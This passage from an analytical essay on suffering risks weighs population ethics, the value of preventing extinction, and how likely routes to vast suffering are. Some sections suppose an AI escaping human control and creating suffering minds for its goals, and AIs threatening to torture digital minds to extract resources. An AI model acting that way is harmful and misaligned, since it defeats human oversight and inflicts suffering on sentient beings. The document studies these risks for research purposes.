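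Because the E-ratio is an expectation, unlikely disasters can dominate it. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 10% chance of one with no happiness and 200 units of suffering. Expected happiness is 90 and expected suffering is 20.9, so the E-ratio is about 0.23. The future is then bad on balance for anyone whose N-ratio is above about 4.3, even though the more likely future has a hundred times as much happiness as suffering.

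Someone who thinks an hour of torture is 1,000 times as large as an hour of joy can include this when estimating the E-ratio, but should then leave it out of the N-ratio to avoid counting it twice. Contestabile's *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from the survey by Caviola and colleagues to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, which makes the world total negative. Such totals depend heavily on which score on the report's 0-to-10 scale is treated as neutral. If it is 5, a person at 7 and a person at 3 cancel out when suffering and happiness have equal weight, and total −1 when suffering has 1.5 times the weight. If it is 4, the same two people total +1.5 with that extra weight on suffering.

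Animals make the present E-ratio even more uncertain. Mogensen notes that almost all beings with well-being are non-human animals, and that a single cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die early. Whether these very short lives contain more suffering than happiness, and how much of each, could affect the total more than any human life evaluation.

Multiplying the two ratios shows whether a future is better than nothing, which matters when the alternative is an empty world, but not how to spend the next grant. In the example with two futures, someone with an N-ratio of 1 considers the future good on balance. Yet by their weighting, lowering the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 9% and raising that of the happy one to 91% would gain 2.99 units, 1.99 of them from reduced suffering.

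## Valuing the main alternative, preventing human extinction

Whether the future is better than an empty world matters most for valuing the main alternative to s-risk work, preventing human extinction. Preventing extinction would save the people alive at the time from an early death and let later generations exist.

The first benefit is large on its own. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, which excludes future generations, estimates that if everyone in a world of 7.6 billion people died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. The post assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century and a project that would lower that risk to 0.99% for $1 billion a year. In its model, the mean cost of saving a year of life is $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

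People with almost any moral view care about those deaths, but the deaths are a tiny part of the loss that advocates of extinction prevention usually have in mind. If humanity kept its present size for a million years, 100 trillion people would live a total of 8,000 trillion years, about 32,000 times as many as people alive today would lose. More than 99.99% of the value at stake would then be in lives that would otherwise never begin. Those lives count in favour of preventing extinction only if adding happy lives is good, which is a value judgement, and if a surviving civilisation would do more good than harm, which is largely an empirical question.

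### Is it good to add happy lives?

The total view ranks populations by total happiness minus total suffering, the same sum classical utilitarians use. Happiness counts equally whether it is in a new life or in one that would exist anyway. The view is simple and ranks all possible populations consistently. It also implies that extinction would be an enormous loss if most future lives would be happy.

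The best-known difficulty with the total view is that a large enough number of lives can make up for their low quality. Philosophers call one severe form of this problem the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, one world might contain ten billion people with flawless lives worth 100 units each, for a total of 1 trillion. In a second world, 100 billion people live in torment at −100 each, and another 12 trillion have lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each. The second world's total is 2 trillion, so it ranks above the first on the total view. Giving suffering a higher but still finite weight only raises the number of barely good lives required.

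DiGiovanni, in a critique of the case for preventing extinction, thinks this result is a strong reason to doubt that happiness can always make up for extreme suffering. But the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every way of ranking populations violates at least one of five principles, each of which is very hard to deny. DiGiovanni therefore recommends considerable uncertainty about whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

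Many people believe that a couple has a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in constant agony, but no comparable reason to conceive a child who would be happy. This idea underlies the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. DiGiovanni points out in the beginner's guide that someone can accept the Asymmetry without giving suffering any priority among people who already exist. They would still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today, but wouldn't count the 100 trillion future lives as a further reason to prevent it.

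Defenders of the Asymmetry have to explain why future misery should count when future happiness doesn't. The philosopher Johann Frick (2020) compares creating people with making promises. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but the fact that they would keep it is no reason to make it. Similarly, parents have a reason to make their child's life go well, but the fact that it would go well is no reason to have the child. Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise one is bound to break.

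Real choices also involve uncertainty. Any child might turn out to have a terrible life, so if possible misery counts against having children and possible happiness never counts in favour, nobody should have any. Teruji Thomas (2019) looks for a complete theory that includes the Asymmetry and handles such risks sensibly. Thomas sets out several, because the Asymmetry leaves important questions open, such as whether happy lives can offset miserable ones. On a strict version they can't, so a future with 99 happy lives for every miserable one is worse than no future. On a milder version, happy lives can cancel out misery but never make the total positive, so the same future is neutral.

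Nick Beckstead (2013) objects that asymmetric views make extinction look desirable, since the future will surely contain some miserable people. The milder version escapes this objection if there are enough happy lives, but it is hard to state consistently. Suppose adding a person with a life worth 5 units is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a life worth 10. Then the two additions must be equally good, although the second life is better for the person who lives it. In a 2017 review of the field, Hilary Greaves found it remarkably difficult to turn this kind of neutrality into an acceptable ranking.

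A defender can answer that the Asymmetry concerns what people have reason to do, which may depend on the available options. Nobody has to have a child, but anyone who has one and could give it either life should give it the better one. This answer fits well with the comparison to promises, but it is less helpful to a funder, who would like a fixed ranking of possible futures before dividing a budget between them.

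People who reject the Asymmetry needn't value happy lives as the total view does. Vinding (2022) argues that common views about population still favour preventing the worst futures. DiGiovanni summarizes these views as holding that each additional happy life adds less value than the last, while an additional miserable life is just as bad however many there already are.

To see roughly how much difference this makes, suppose a happy life is worth 1 unit at today's population, a miserable life is always worth −1, and all happy lives together can never be worth more than 20 billion units. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to a future with a trillion happy lives then gains at most 0.2 billion units. Moving one point from a future with a trillion miserable lives to an empty future gains 10 billion units, at least 50 times as much.

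Population size can even determine whether a mixed future is good. If 1% of people are miserable, a population of one trillion has a total value of about +10 billion, but a population of ten trillion with the same proportions has a total value of about −80 billion. Diminishing returns also have the strange consequence that the value of a happy child's life depends on how many happy people live in distant galaxies the child will never hear of. And the advantage in the model disappears if the probability of the miserable future is 50 times harder to change.

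Welfare may not be the only reason to care about survival. Fanciullo writes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently appealed to values connected with the existence of humanity itself. Such values could give someone who is indifferent to adding happy lives a further reason to prevent extinction. But they don't obviously grow with the number of future people, so it is unclear how they could matter as much as suffering on an astronomical scale.

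### Exposing some people to risk for the happiness of others

In the 2025 analysis, Knutsson denies that missing happiness is a problem that anyone needs to solve, and he sees no loss in happy lives that never begin. He thinks a lifeless planet is no disaster, however long it stays lifeless. He considers the deaths and suffering of people alive at the time of extinction very bad, but he would treat them like other deaths and suffering, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because there are more of them. He also doubts that cultures, species or civilisations have value apart from the individuals in them, and he compares accepting severe suffering for such a value with accepting the deaths of innocent people for national glory.

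Knutsson's argument about who bears the risk may persuade people who don't share these views. In many ordinary gambles, the person who might lose is also the one who might win. But a very good long-term future and a very bad one would contain different people, so the victims of the bad one would never have had a chance at the happiness of the good one. Someone who promotes survival for the sake of future happiness therefore accepts a risk of extreme harm to some people, without their consent, for the benefit of others. Reducing s-risks doesn't involve this kind of trade, and Knutsson expects people to object mainly that something else is more urgent.

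The same reasoning counts against having children, since every child runs some risk of agony and can't consent to it. People who think parents do nothing wrong have to explain why a civilisation is different, perhaps because the possible harm is so much larger. Preventing extinction also doesn't obviously impose a risk on anyone. A scientist who stops a pandemic doesn't create later generations or decide how they treat each other. Knutsson suggests that choosing not to create someone may not count as exposing others to the risks that person would have reduced. If omissions and distant consequences matter less, his case against preventing extinction could be weaker too.

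### Would a surviving civilisation do more good than harm?

Even someone who accepts the total view has to judge what humanity would do with its future. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) makes the most detailed case for optimism. It focuses on futures in which humans or their descendants settle space, because those futures account for nearly all of the expected number of beings.

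Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spread across many planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but humans are a small minority. For each human, there are three to four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They think that the average life on a factory farm is probably bad and that wild animals' lives may be bad too. They expect the number of animals per human to fall.

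The result depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gives a positive total if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, and a negative one if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's has about a million, so one human counts as much as 86,000 bees under the first rule and about 290 under the second. No experiment can show which rule is correct, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that simple extrapolation does not settle the question.

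DiGiovanni agrees that extrapolation is a poor guide. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. Future people could make the same mistake with digital minds, which may be even harder to empathize with than animals.

The more important argument for optimism is that future agents' deliberate efforts should produce more good than harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents to have powerful tools for getting what they want. The agents will probably care about the same things as we do, or about things we are indifferent to, and they seem very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad.

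However, people can cause suffering without aiming to, as they do in factory farming. DiGiovanni also doubts that having wiser descendants guarantees a good future, because their decisions could be better than ours and still not be good enough. And the values that spread furthest in a large civilisation may do so because they are good at spreading, whether or not they improve the welfare of the powerless.

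DiGiovanni's other objection is that good outcomes may be harder to produce than bad ones. Many people think a good life needs love, knowledge, freedom and contact with reality as well as pleasure, so a world of mindless pleasure wouldn't be very good, whereas a world of mindless pain would be terrible. If value requires many ingredients and disvalue only one, a future that gets some of the ingredients wrong could be bad on balance even for someone who doesn't give suffering extra weight. This weakens the argument from what future agents will want, although good enough futures could still make the expected value positive even if they are rare.

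*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, also relies on the idea that value is easily lost. They separate humanity's chance of surviving from how well things would go if it did. Suppose the chance is 80% and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while achieving the best future with the chance of survival still at 80% would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. They think humanity could easily end up with only a small part of the possible value, because even a rich and free society could make one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

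This argument supports improving the future over merely securing it, but it doesn't necessarily support reducing s-risks. A future at 10% of the maximum value is still good. The missing 90% could be entirely happiness that nobody creates, which people who accept the Asymmetry wouldn't regard as a loss. The comparison also covers only the size of the two problems. If moving from 10% to 11% is a hundred times harder than removing a twentieth of the extinction risk, working on survival could still do more good for the same effort.

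Brauner and Grosse-Holz give another reason for preventing extinction: others might settle space if humans die out. Another species could evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials could arrive, and they might cause more suffering than humans would. DiGiovanni works out how much worse their settlement would have to be for this argument to persuade someone who thinks human space settlement would be bad. If the chance of someone else settling the same region after human extinction is 20%, their settlement has to be more than five times as bad as ours for human survival to be the lesser evil. At 50%, it has to be more than twice as bad. Late arrivals would probably reach a smaller region, so their settlement would have to be even worse than these figures suggest. We know of only one species that might settle space, so both percentages are guesses.

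Future humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this could outweigh the suffering humans would cause, assuming future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10 and calculates that this change alone reverses the result. Neither ratio is based on data, so the estimate is weak evidence either way.

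Some people would rather keep humanity alive and let later generations decide whether to settle space. This is the argument from option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing extinction but consider this argument weak, because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents. A later post makes the same point in its title, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. Wise descendants would avoid creating vast suffering, but in most futures with s-risks they would lack the power to prevent it. Survival does preserve the chance to discover that our values or our picture of the universe are mistaken, which is worth something on any view.

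The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. DiGiovanni thinks preventing extinction is probably good if happiness and suffering count about equally and adding happy lives is good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that space settlement may look undesirable to people who give suffering much more weight than happiness, and they rate efforts to prevent extinction as anything from neutral to extremely positive, depending on the moral view. They also count side effects of these efforts, such as better global coordination. DiGiovanni replies that someone who mainly wants more coordination should usually promote it directly.

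Attitudes to risk can matter even when people agree on the facts and on the value of each outcome. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of being worth 100 units and a 10% chance of being worth −400, so its expected value is 50. A cautious person might give the worst 10% of possibilities 25% of the total weight, which lowers the future's value to −25. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that decision theories of this kind sometimes favour extinction even when combined with moral views that normally support preventing it. Readers can take this as an argument against preventing extinction or against such decision theories.

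### How long would the future last?

All these estimates assume that humanity, once saved, has a long future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that extinction is a serious danger. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of dying out this century, and expects the danger to continue, should also expect humanity to die out soon afterwards even if it survives this century.

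His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of everything after the current danger is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, since it secures one century and a chance at all the later ones. The project is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk cancels out because a higher risk means the project raises the chance of survival by more, but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive. Reducing the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. If the project instead removes a fixed number of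 percentage points, it is a hundred times less valuable when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%.

Later centuries could be more valuable than ours because of larger populations and better lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. The faster value is expected to grow, the more a high background risk reduces the value of preventing extinction.

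Anyone who thinks that extinction risk is high now and that survival is enormously valuable has to believe in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a dangerous period that ends when humanity learns to manage its technology. The next table shows Thorstad's results for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during that period. Values are given as multiples of the value of the present century.

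| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The value of preventing extinction is very large only if the danger ends soon and almost completely, which Thorstad doubts. Future technology will probably be more powerful than today's, and he finds the argument that growing wisdom will protect us too vague. Others suggest that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. He objects that this treats consumption as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction worry about new technologies. He doesn't address whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period. This is a serious gap, because many people who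 believe in a time of perils expect AI to end it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, accepts that the chance of extinction is a reason to discount the future, as economists already do, but rejects his conclusion. One reason to doubt his conclusion is uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the danger will last 50 centuries and gives the best case in the table a 5% chance. The average is about 8 centuries, nearly all of it from the best case. This is a good reply for people who accept expected value, but it makes the value of preventing extinction depend on a small chance of a huge benefit, and critics often object to s-risk work for the same reason.

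Sustained exponential growth could make the expected value of the future infinite. At a constant risk of 20% per century, this would happen if each century were worth at least 25% more than the one before. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends this kind of model to cubic growth, which is slower in the long run, and to growth that levels off. It finds that the cumulative value of reducing risk settles at a finite amount in all 20 of its scenarios.

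High background extinction risk lowers the value of preventing extinction, but it also lowers the expected suffering that s-risk work could prevent, so it isn't an argument for working on s-risks instead. A civilisation that will probably die out within a few centuries has little time to spread suffering through the galaxy. An exception could be a terrible future that was unusually stable, for example because a permanent dictatorship had eliminated the dangers that threaten freer societies. Preventing that future could avert far more than a century of suffering, even if an ordinary civilisation would soon have died out.

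### How preventing extinction affects s-risks

If humanity dies out, it can't cause suffering on other planets. Suffering that humans might have relieved elsewhere would continue, but Gloor considers that a smaller concern because the universe appears to be empty. It seems to follow that preventing extinction raises s-risks. For pandemics and nuclear wars, however, the effect depends on what would have happened after the disaster. (An AI that killed everyone might settle space itself, which makes extinction from AI a different case.)

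Most large catastrophes would leave survivors. In 2018, after talking to researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Gloor estimated that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would be about 80 to 93% likely only to delay space settlement, leaving a 7 to 20% chance that it would prevent settlement permanently. A delay hardly matters in itself, since galaxies last for billions of years. Gloor hadn't studied the matter in much detail, so his range is an informed guess, and it predates the past eight years of work on these risks.

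It does matter whether the rebuilt civilisation would be better or worse than ours. If 80% of catastrophes only cause a delay, averting one lowers expected suffering if the rebuilt civilisation would cause more than 1.25 times as much suffering as ours will. If 93% do, the threshold is about 1.08 times as much. It falls further if another species might settle space after humans are gone.

A rebuilt civilisation might have harsher values, more hostile states and less trust between them. It would also have less fossil fuel left, which could slow technological progress and give institutions more time to mature, or could keep people poor. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would probably be worse than ours, but he isn't confident. He tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes somewhat increases s-risks, because it makes settling space more likely and a rebuilt civilisation wouldn't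 be enough worse to outweigh that. The thresholds are so close to 1 that a modestly more pessimistic view of the rebuilt civilisation would reverse this conclusion.

Particular projects can differ from the average. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely may also make later arms races less likely, which would reduce s-risks in every future where humanity survives. Helping survivors rebuild looks worse for reducing suffering if it only makes recovery more likely, because it adds futures in which a damaged civilisation settles space. But stores of alternative food might mainly help a society that would have recovered anyway recover from a stronger position. DiGiovanni sees promise in preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation, even for people who prioritise reducing suffering.

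Even so, neither Gloor nor DiGiovanni favours making extinction more likely. Gloor thinks morality includes respecting other people's goals as well as caring about their suffering, and nearly everyone wants humanity to continue. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, so people object to it for their own and their families' sake, whatever they think about the far future. He sees preventing it as part of a fair compromise between people with different values, and thinks those who prioritise reducing suffering should look for more cooperative ways to do so. DiGiovanni adds that trying to cause extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and could instead cause a catastrophe short of extinction. On Gloor's figures, this is what would usually happen, and the survivors would go on to build the kind of civilisation he considers more prone to s-risks.

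## Estimating how likely and how large suffering risks are

A rebuilt civilisation may be more prone to s-risks than ours, but it is hard to say how prone ours is. There are no past cases to count, so we have to estimate the risk by working out how an s-risk could happen and by looking at smaller disasters with similar causes.

### Building an estimate without a track record

One method is to list possible routes to vast suffering, split each route into conditions that must all hold, give each condition a range of probabilities, and combine the ranges. The next table does this for a route through digital minds, using invented numbers. The probabilities in each row assume that the conditions in the rows above hold.

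| Condition | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Someone makes them in vast numbers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Many of them suffer severely | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody stops it | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| All four | 0.025% | 2% | 23% |

Assuming the earlier conditions hold changes the estimate, because bad conditions tend to occur together. The 25% in the fourth row is the chance that a society which has already let many digital minds suffer also fails to stop it. Someone who instead estimated how often societies in general fail to stop large-scale cruelty might say 10%, which would lower the route's probability from 2% to 0.8%.

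The high total is about 900 times the low one, although it would be a coincidence if all four conditions were at the same end of their ranges. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that in models of AI catastrophe with several steps, the spread around the estimates matters at least as much as the central figures. Suppose each of the four conditions is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. Each condition then has an average probability of 50%, and the route has an average probability of 6.25%. But 11 of the 16 possible combinations put the route below 1%, while one puts it at 66%. The route is therefore probably very unlikely, but an expected value calculation should still use 6.25%, because that average accounts for the combination that puts it at 66%.

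If a single unknown fact, such as how much people will care about minds unlike their own, determines whether all four conditions are 10% likely or all four are 90% likely, the average probability that all four hold rises to 33%. This kind of dependence between a route's conditions makes the route more likely.

The total chance is lower when the routes depend on a shared condition. Four independent routes with a 2% chance each give a 7.8% chance that at least one happens. Suppose instead that all four require a civilisation that has spread far beyond Earth, and that the chance of this is 10%. If each route's chance is still 2% overall, it is 20% in such a civilisation and zero otherwise. The chance of at least one is then 59% if the civilisation spreads, and 5.9% overall. If the shared condition has only a 2.5% chance, and each route is 80% likely once it holds, the total is 2.5%, slightly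 more than the 2% for a single route. A long list of routes is therefore weak evidence of a high total risk if they all depend on the same unlikely development.

### Indifference and economic use

Factory farming is the most important precedent for this route. According to DiGiovanni's figures, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, while the human population roughly doubled. Suffering can grow very quickly when it makes a popular product cheaper. Slavery worked in a similar way. DiGiovanni notes that, apart from punishments, slaveholders generally didn't aim to cause suffering, but they allowed it because they gave little moral consideration to the victims.

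Digital minds could end up in the same position if a large civilisation used them for its computational work. The risk depends largely on how hard it is to build digital workers that hardly suffer. DiGiovanni expects this s-risk to be unlikely by default if building them is very easy, but some developers may not do it if it takes real effort.

Daniel suggests that the first artificial minds able to suffer could be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language, so people might create them in huge numbers without noticing their suffering. An AI that escaped human control could also cause suffering while pursuing a pointless goal such as making paperclips. It might guide its worker programs with something like the pain that teaches people not to touch a hot plate. It might also simulate other civilisations in enough detail to predict what they will do. If the simulated beings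 were sentient, a simulation of how life evolves could contain many generations of suffering animals, and removing the suffering would make the simulation less accurate.

The last condition in the table, that nobody stops it, looks worryingly plausible here. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, points out that humanity has been slow to extend moral concern to new groups, and that developers, consumers and policymakers would have an incentive to deny that AI systems are sentient if admitting it were expensive. People might also believe that a friendly AI companion is sentient but that an equally advanced system working in the background is not. Society could also make the opposite mistake and spend a great deal on the welfare of systems that feel nothing, which would be a waste but not an s-risk.

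This route has the strongest precedent because factory farming is recent, enormous and not driven by malice, and it has continued even though many people know that farm animals suffer. The comparison is limited because software designers might be able to leave out the capacity for pain, which is part of farm animals' biology.

### Rulers who want others to suffer

Some people enjoy cruelty, and some of them gain power. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). DiGiovanni infers that people who want to increase suffering may be unusually good at social manipulation and unusually keen on power. So far, every cruel dictator has died or lost power, but one with advanced technology might be able to make the regime permanent.

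A wish for retribution is much more common than sadism. Many people feel that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than necessary to deter or reform them, and hostility towards other groups can strengthen that feeling. Because this attitude appears throughout history, DiGiovanni thinks it is relatively likely to last into the far future unless people argue against it.

AI systems could acquire similar motives. Training might select for spite, as evolution sometimes has, or a system might imitate the vengefulness in human writing. Designers trying to make an AI reduce suffering could also make a mistake that causes it to increase suffering, which is called a near miss. DiGiovanni cites a harmless example from 2019, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.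 The danger is greatest when designers nearly succeed, because most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering and most failures to control an AI therefore wouldn't have this result.

Daniel considers it very unlikely that anyone will create suffering for its own sake on a vast scale, and thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about. History mostly supports him, since even very cruel dictators have usually wanted obedience, wealth or the destruction of particular groups, and none of these aims requires an astronomical number of victims. But deliberate suffering could be far more intense than suffering caused as a side effect, so evil intent could matter more for the size of s-risks than for their likelihood.

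### Conflict between powerful agents

Daniel illustrates this route with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A man called Matt has to make Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, run a smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up her experience of time, so she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt gets nothing out of her suffering except her obedience. Hostage-taking, sieges and torture during interrogation often use suffering for the same purpose.

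Powerful AIs could threaten each other in this way. Suppose one AI demands resources from another that cares about digital minds, and threatens to create and torture a billion such minds if the second AI refuses. The second AI would lose 10 units of value by giving in and 100 if the torture happened, so it does better to give in if it thinks the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If it wrongly puts the chance at 5%, it will refuse, and the first AI may carry out the threat to stay credible, even though both would have preferred a deal. DiGiovanni argues that the well-studied causes of war between rational humans would also apply to AIs, to the extent that those AIs behave like rational players in game theory.

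Threats can lead to suffering even if nobody is indifferent to it. A threat to cause suffering works only because its target cares, so moral progress wouldn't remove the danger. But very capable AIs might be able to check each other's intentions, or convince potential enemies that they never give in to threats. Human wars are only a rough guide to how often such agents would fail to reach a deal.

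### Nature on other planets

Future people could spread wildlife by making other planets habitable and stocking them with animals, or by sending microbes to them and leaving the microbes to evolve. DiGiovanni writes that if nobody protected the animals from hunger, disease and predators, each planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history. A few thousand such planets would meet Daniel's definition of an s-risk. Planets seeded with microbes would probably take a very long time to produce that much suffering, since animals appeared on Earth only about three billion years after life began. Planets stocked with animals would take much less time.

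It's less clear why anyone would do this, since digital minds would probably be more useful than animals. The most likely supporters are people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake, as many do today. They tend to see wild animals' suffering as part of nature and not as a problem for humans to solve, so they might not count it as a serious drawback.

There may also be suffering on other planets already. DiGiovanni mentions that billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to sustain life. If some have sentient animals, a future civilisation wouldn't have caused their suffering but might be able to relieve it. It could decline to do so because it doesn't care, has other priorities, or fears making things worse, and better forecasting would weaken only the last of these reasons.

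### How many digital minds there might be

Indifference, cruelty and conflict can cause suffering without digital minds, but the largest cases mostly involve digital minds. Because these routes to suffering share that condition, combining them raises the total probability less than it would if they were independent. The existence of digital minds is also the condition with the best available forecasts.

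For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The questions were only about digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how much they can be benefited or harmed.

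| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Chance that someone will ever create one | 73% |
| Chance of one by 2030 | 20% |
| Chance of one by 2040 | 40% |
| Chance of one by 2050 | 50% |
| Chance of one by 2100 | 65% |
| Years from the first one until they match the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans | 1 |
| Years until they match 1 million humans | 2 |
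| Years until they match 1 billion humans | 5 |
| Years until they match 1 trillion humans | 10 |
| Share of digital minds that humans create on purpose | 37% |
| Overall welfare, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive) | 5 |

The last six answers assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and the final two concern the minds that exist ten years after its creation. That assumption leads to faster forecasts, because it describes a world where digital minds turned out to be fairly easy to make. Participants also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. Among those who didn't answer "never", the average time to match a trillion humans was 498 years.

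Many participants expected rapid growth because a company able to train one digital mind would already have enough computers to run many copies. Others mentioned energy limits, regulation, or a lack of demand for systems that feel anything.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Differences between the subgroups give this worry some support. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among academics, and only 15% among forecasters. The sample included only seven forecasters, too few for a firm conclusion, but they are the participants who make predictions professionally.

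Participants leaned slightly towards expecting overall welfare to be positive, while 20% expected it to be negative. The optimists thought that designers might aim for happiness, that happy systems might work better, and that digital minds might be able to change themselves. The pessimists thought that developers would optimise for usefulness and obedience, that training could be painful, and that the law would offer no protection. The 20% figure isn't the probability of an s-risk, because it covers only the first decade and a negative total could be small. A positive total could also include an enormous number of suffering minds.

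In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), who works at Rethink Priorities, avoids the question of consciousness by counting AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. In part of the analysis, each trait gets 1 to 3 points and a system's weight depends on the square of its total, so a system with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7.

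Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. One estimates demand by listing possible uses, such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters, and guessing how many people will adopt each. The other estimates supply by projecting how many AI chips there will be, how efficient they will become and what share of them might run digital minds. Together, the methods point to hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval covering several orders of magnitude. Shiller doesn't expect a shortage of computing power to be the main limit on their number.

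In the median scenario, most of these minds are companions and assistants for consumers. But unlikely scenarios with extremely large numbers contribute most to the expected total, and in those, most of the minds are participants in simulations or replacements for office workers. If Caviola is right that people may attribute feelings to sociable AIs but not to similar ones in the background, the largest populations could get the least sympathy, which would increase the risk of suffering through indifference.

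Shiller's estimate of billions by 2050 is a count of individuals, while the survey's estimate of a trillion human equivalents within ten years is a measure of total capacity for welfare. Shiller counts individuals by the role they play, so one model that talks to a hundred users as a hundred different friends counts as a hundred minds, and they may have no welfare. In the survey, one digital mind could count for far more than one person, for instance because it runs much faster. Participants mostly doubted that such minds would matter much in the first decade, and their median estimate was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would account for 7.5% of the total.

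If 100 billion people have lived so far, for an average of 30 years each, they have lived about 3 trillion years in total. A trillion digital minds with human capacities would reach that total in three years, and 30 billion would take a century. If they were all in agony, either population could suffer more than humans have in their whole history, without ever leaving Earth. But an s-risk has to far exceed all past suffering on Earth, and including animals makes that total enormously larger. The populations Shiller expects by 2050 are therefore too small to amount to an s-risk by themselves, but they could establish how people treat the much larger ones that might follow.

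### Published judgements about likelihood

Few writers have said how likely s-risks are, and those who have were usually judging different things.

| Who and when | What they were judging | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | Not much less likely than extinction from AI |
| 80,000 Hours, undated | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction |
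| DiGiovanni, 2023 or later | The worst s-risks | Apparently much less likely than extinction |
| Gloor, 2018, revised 2021 | Near-ideal futures in space, compared with settled futures that have far less happiness | About 40 times less likely |

None of these is an absolute probability. Rozas attributes one to Baumann, but it is only a lower bound of 1 in 1,000.

The first two judgements could both be true. Suppose extinction from AI has a 10% chance and a future with vast severe suffering has a 5% chance. Suppose also that in one of every 50 such futures, suffering outweighs happiness even when the two count equally. S-risks by Daniel's definition are then half as likely as extinction from AI. Outcomes worse than extinction have a 0.1% chance, which is a hundredth of the chance of extinction from AI.

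But the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Several of Daniel's examples involve an AI that has escaped human control and creates suffering minds for its own purposes. Such a future might contain hardly any happiness, so nearly everyone would consider it worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an AI might kill everyone and go on developing technology, so such a future could even begin with extinction. If futures like this make up a large part of all s-risks, then s-risks should be about equally likely under either definition. So there also seems to be a real disagreement about how often an uncontrolled AI would create minds that suffer.

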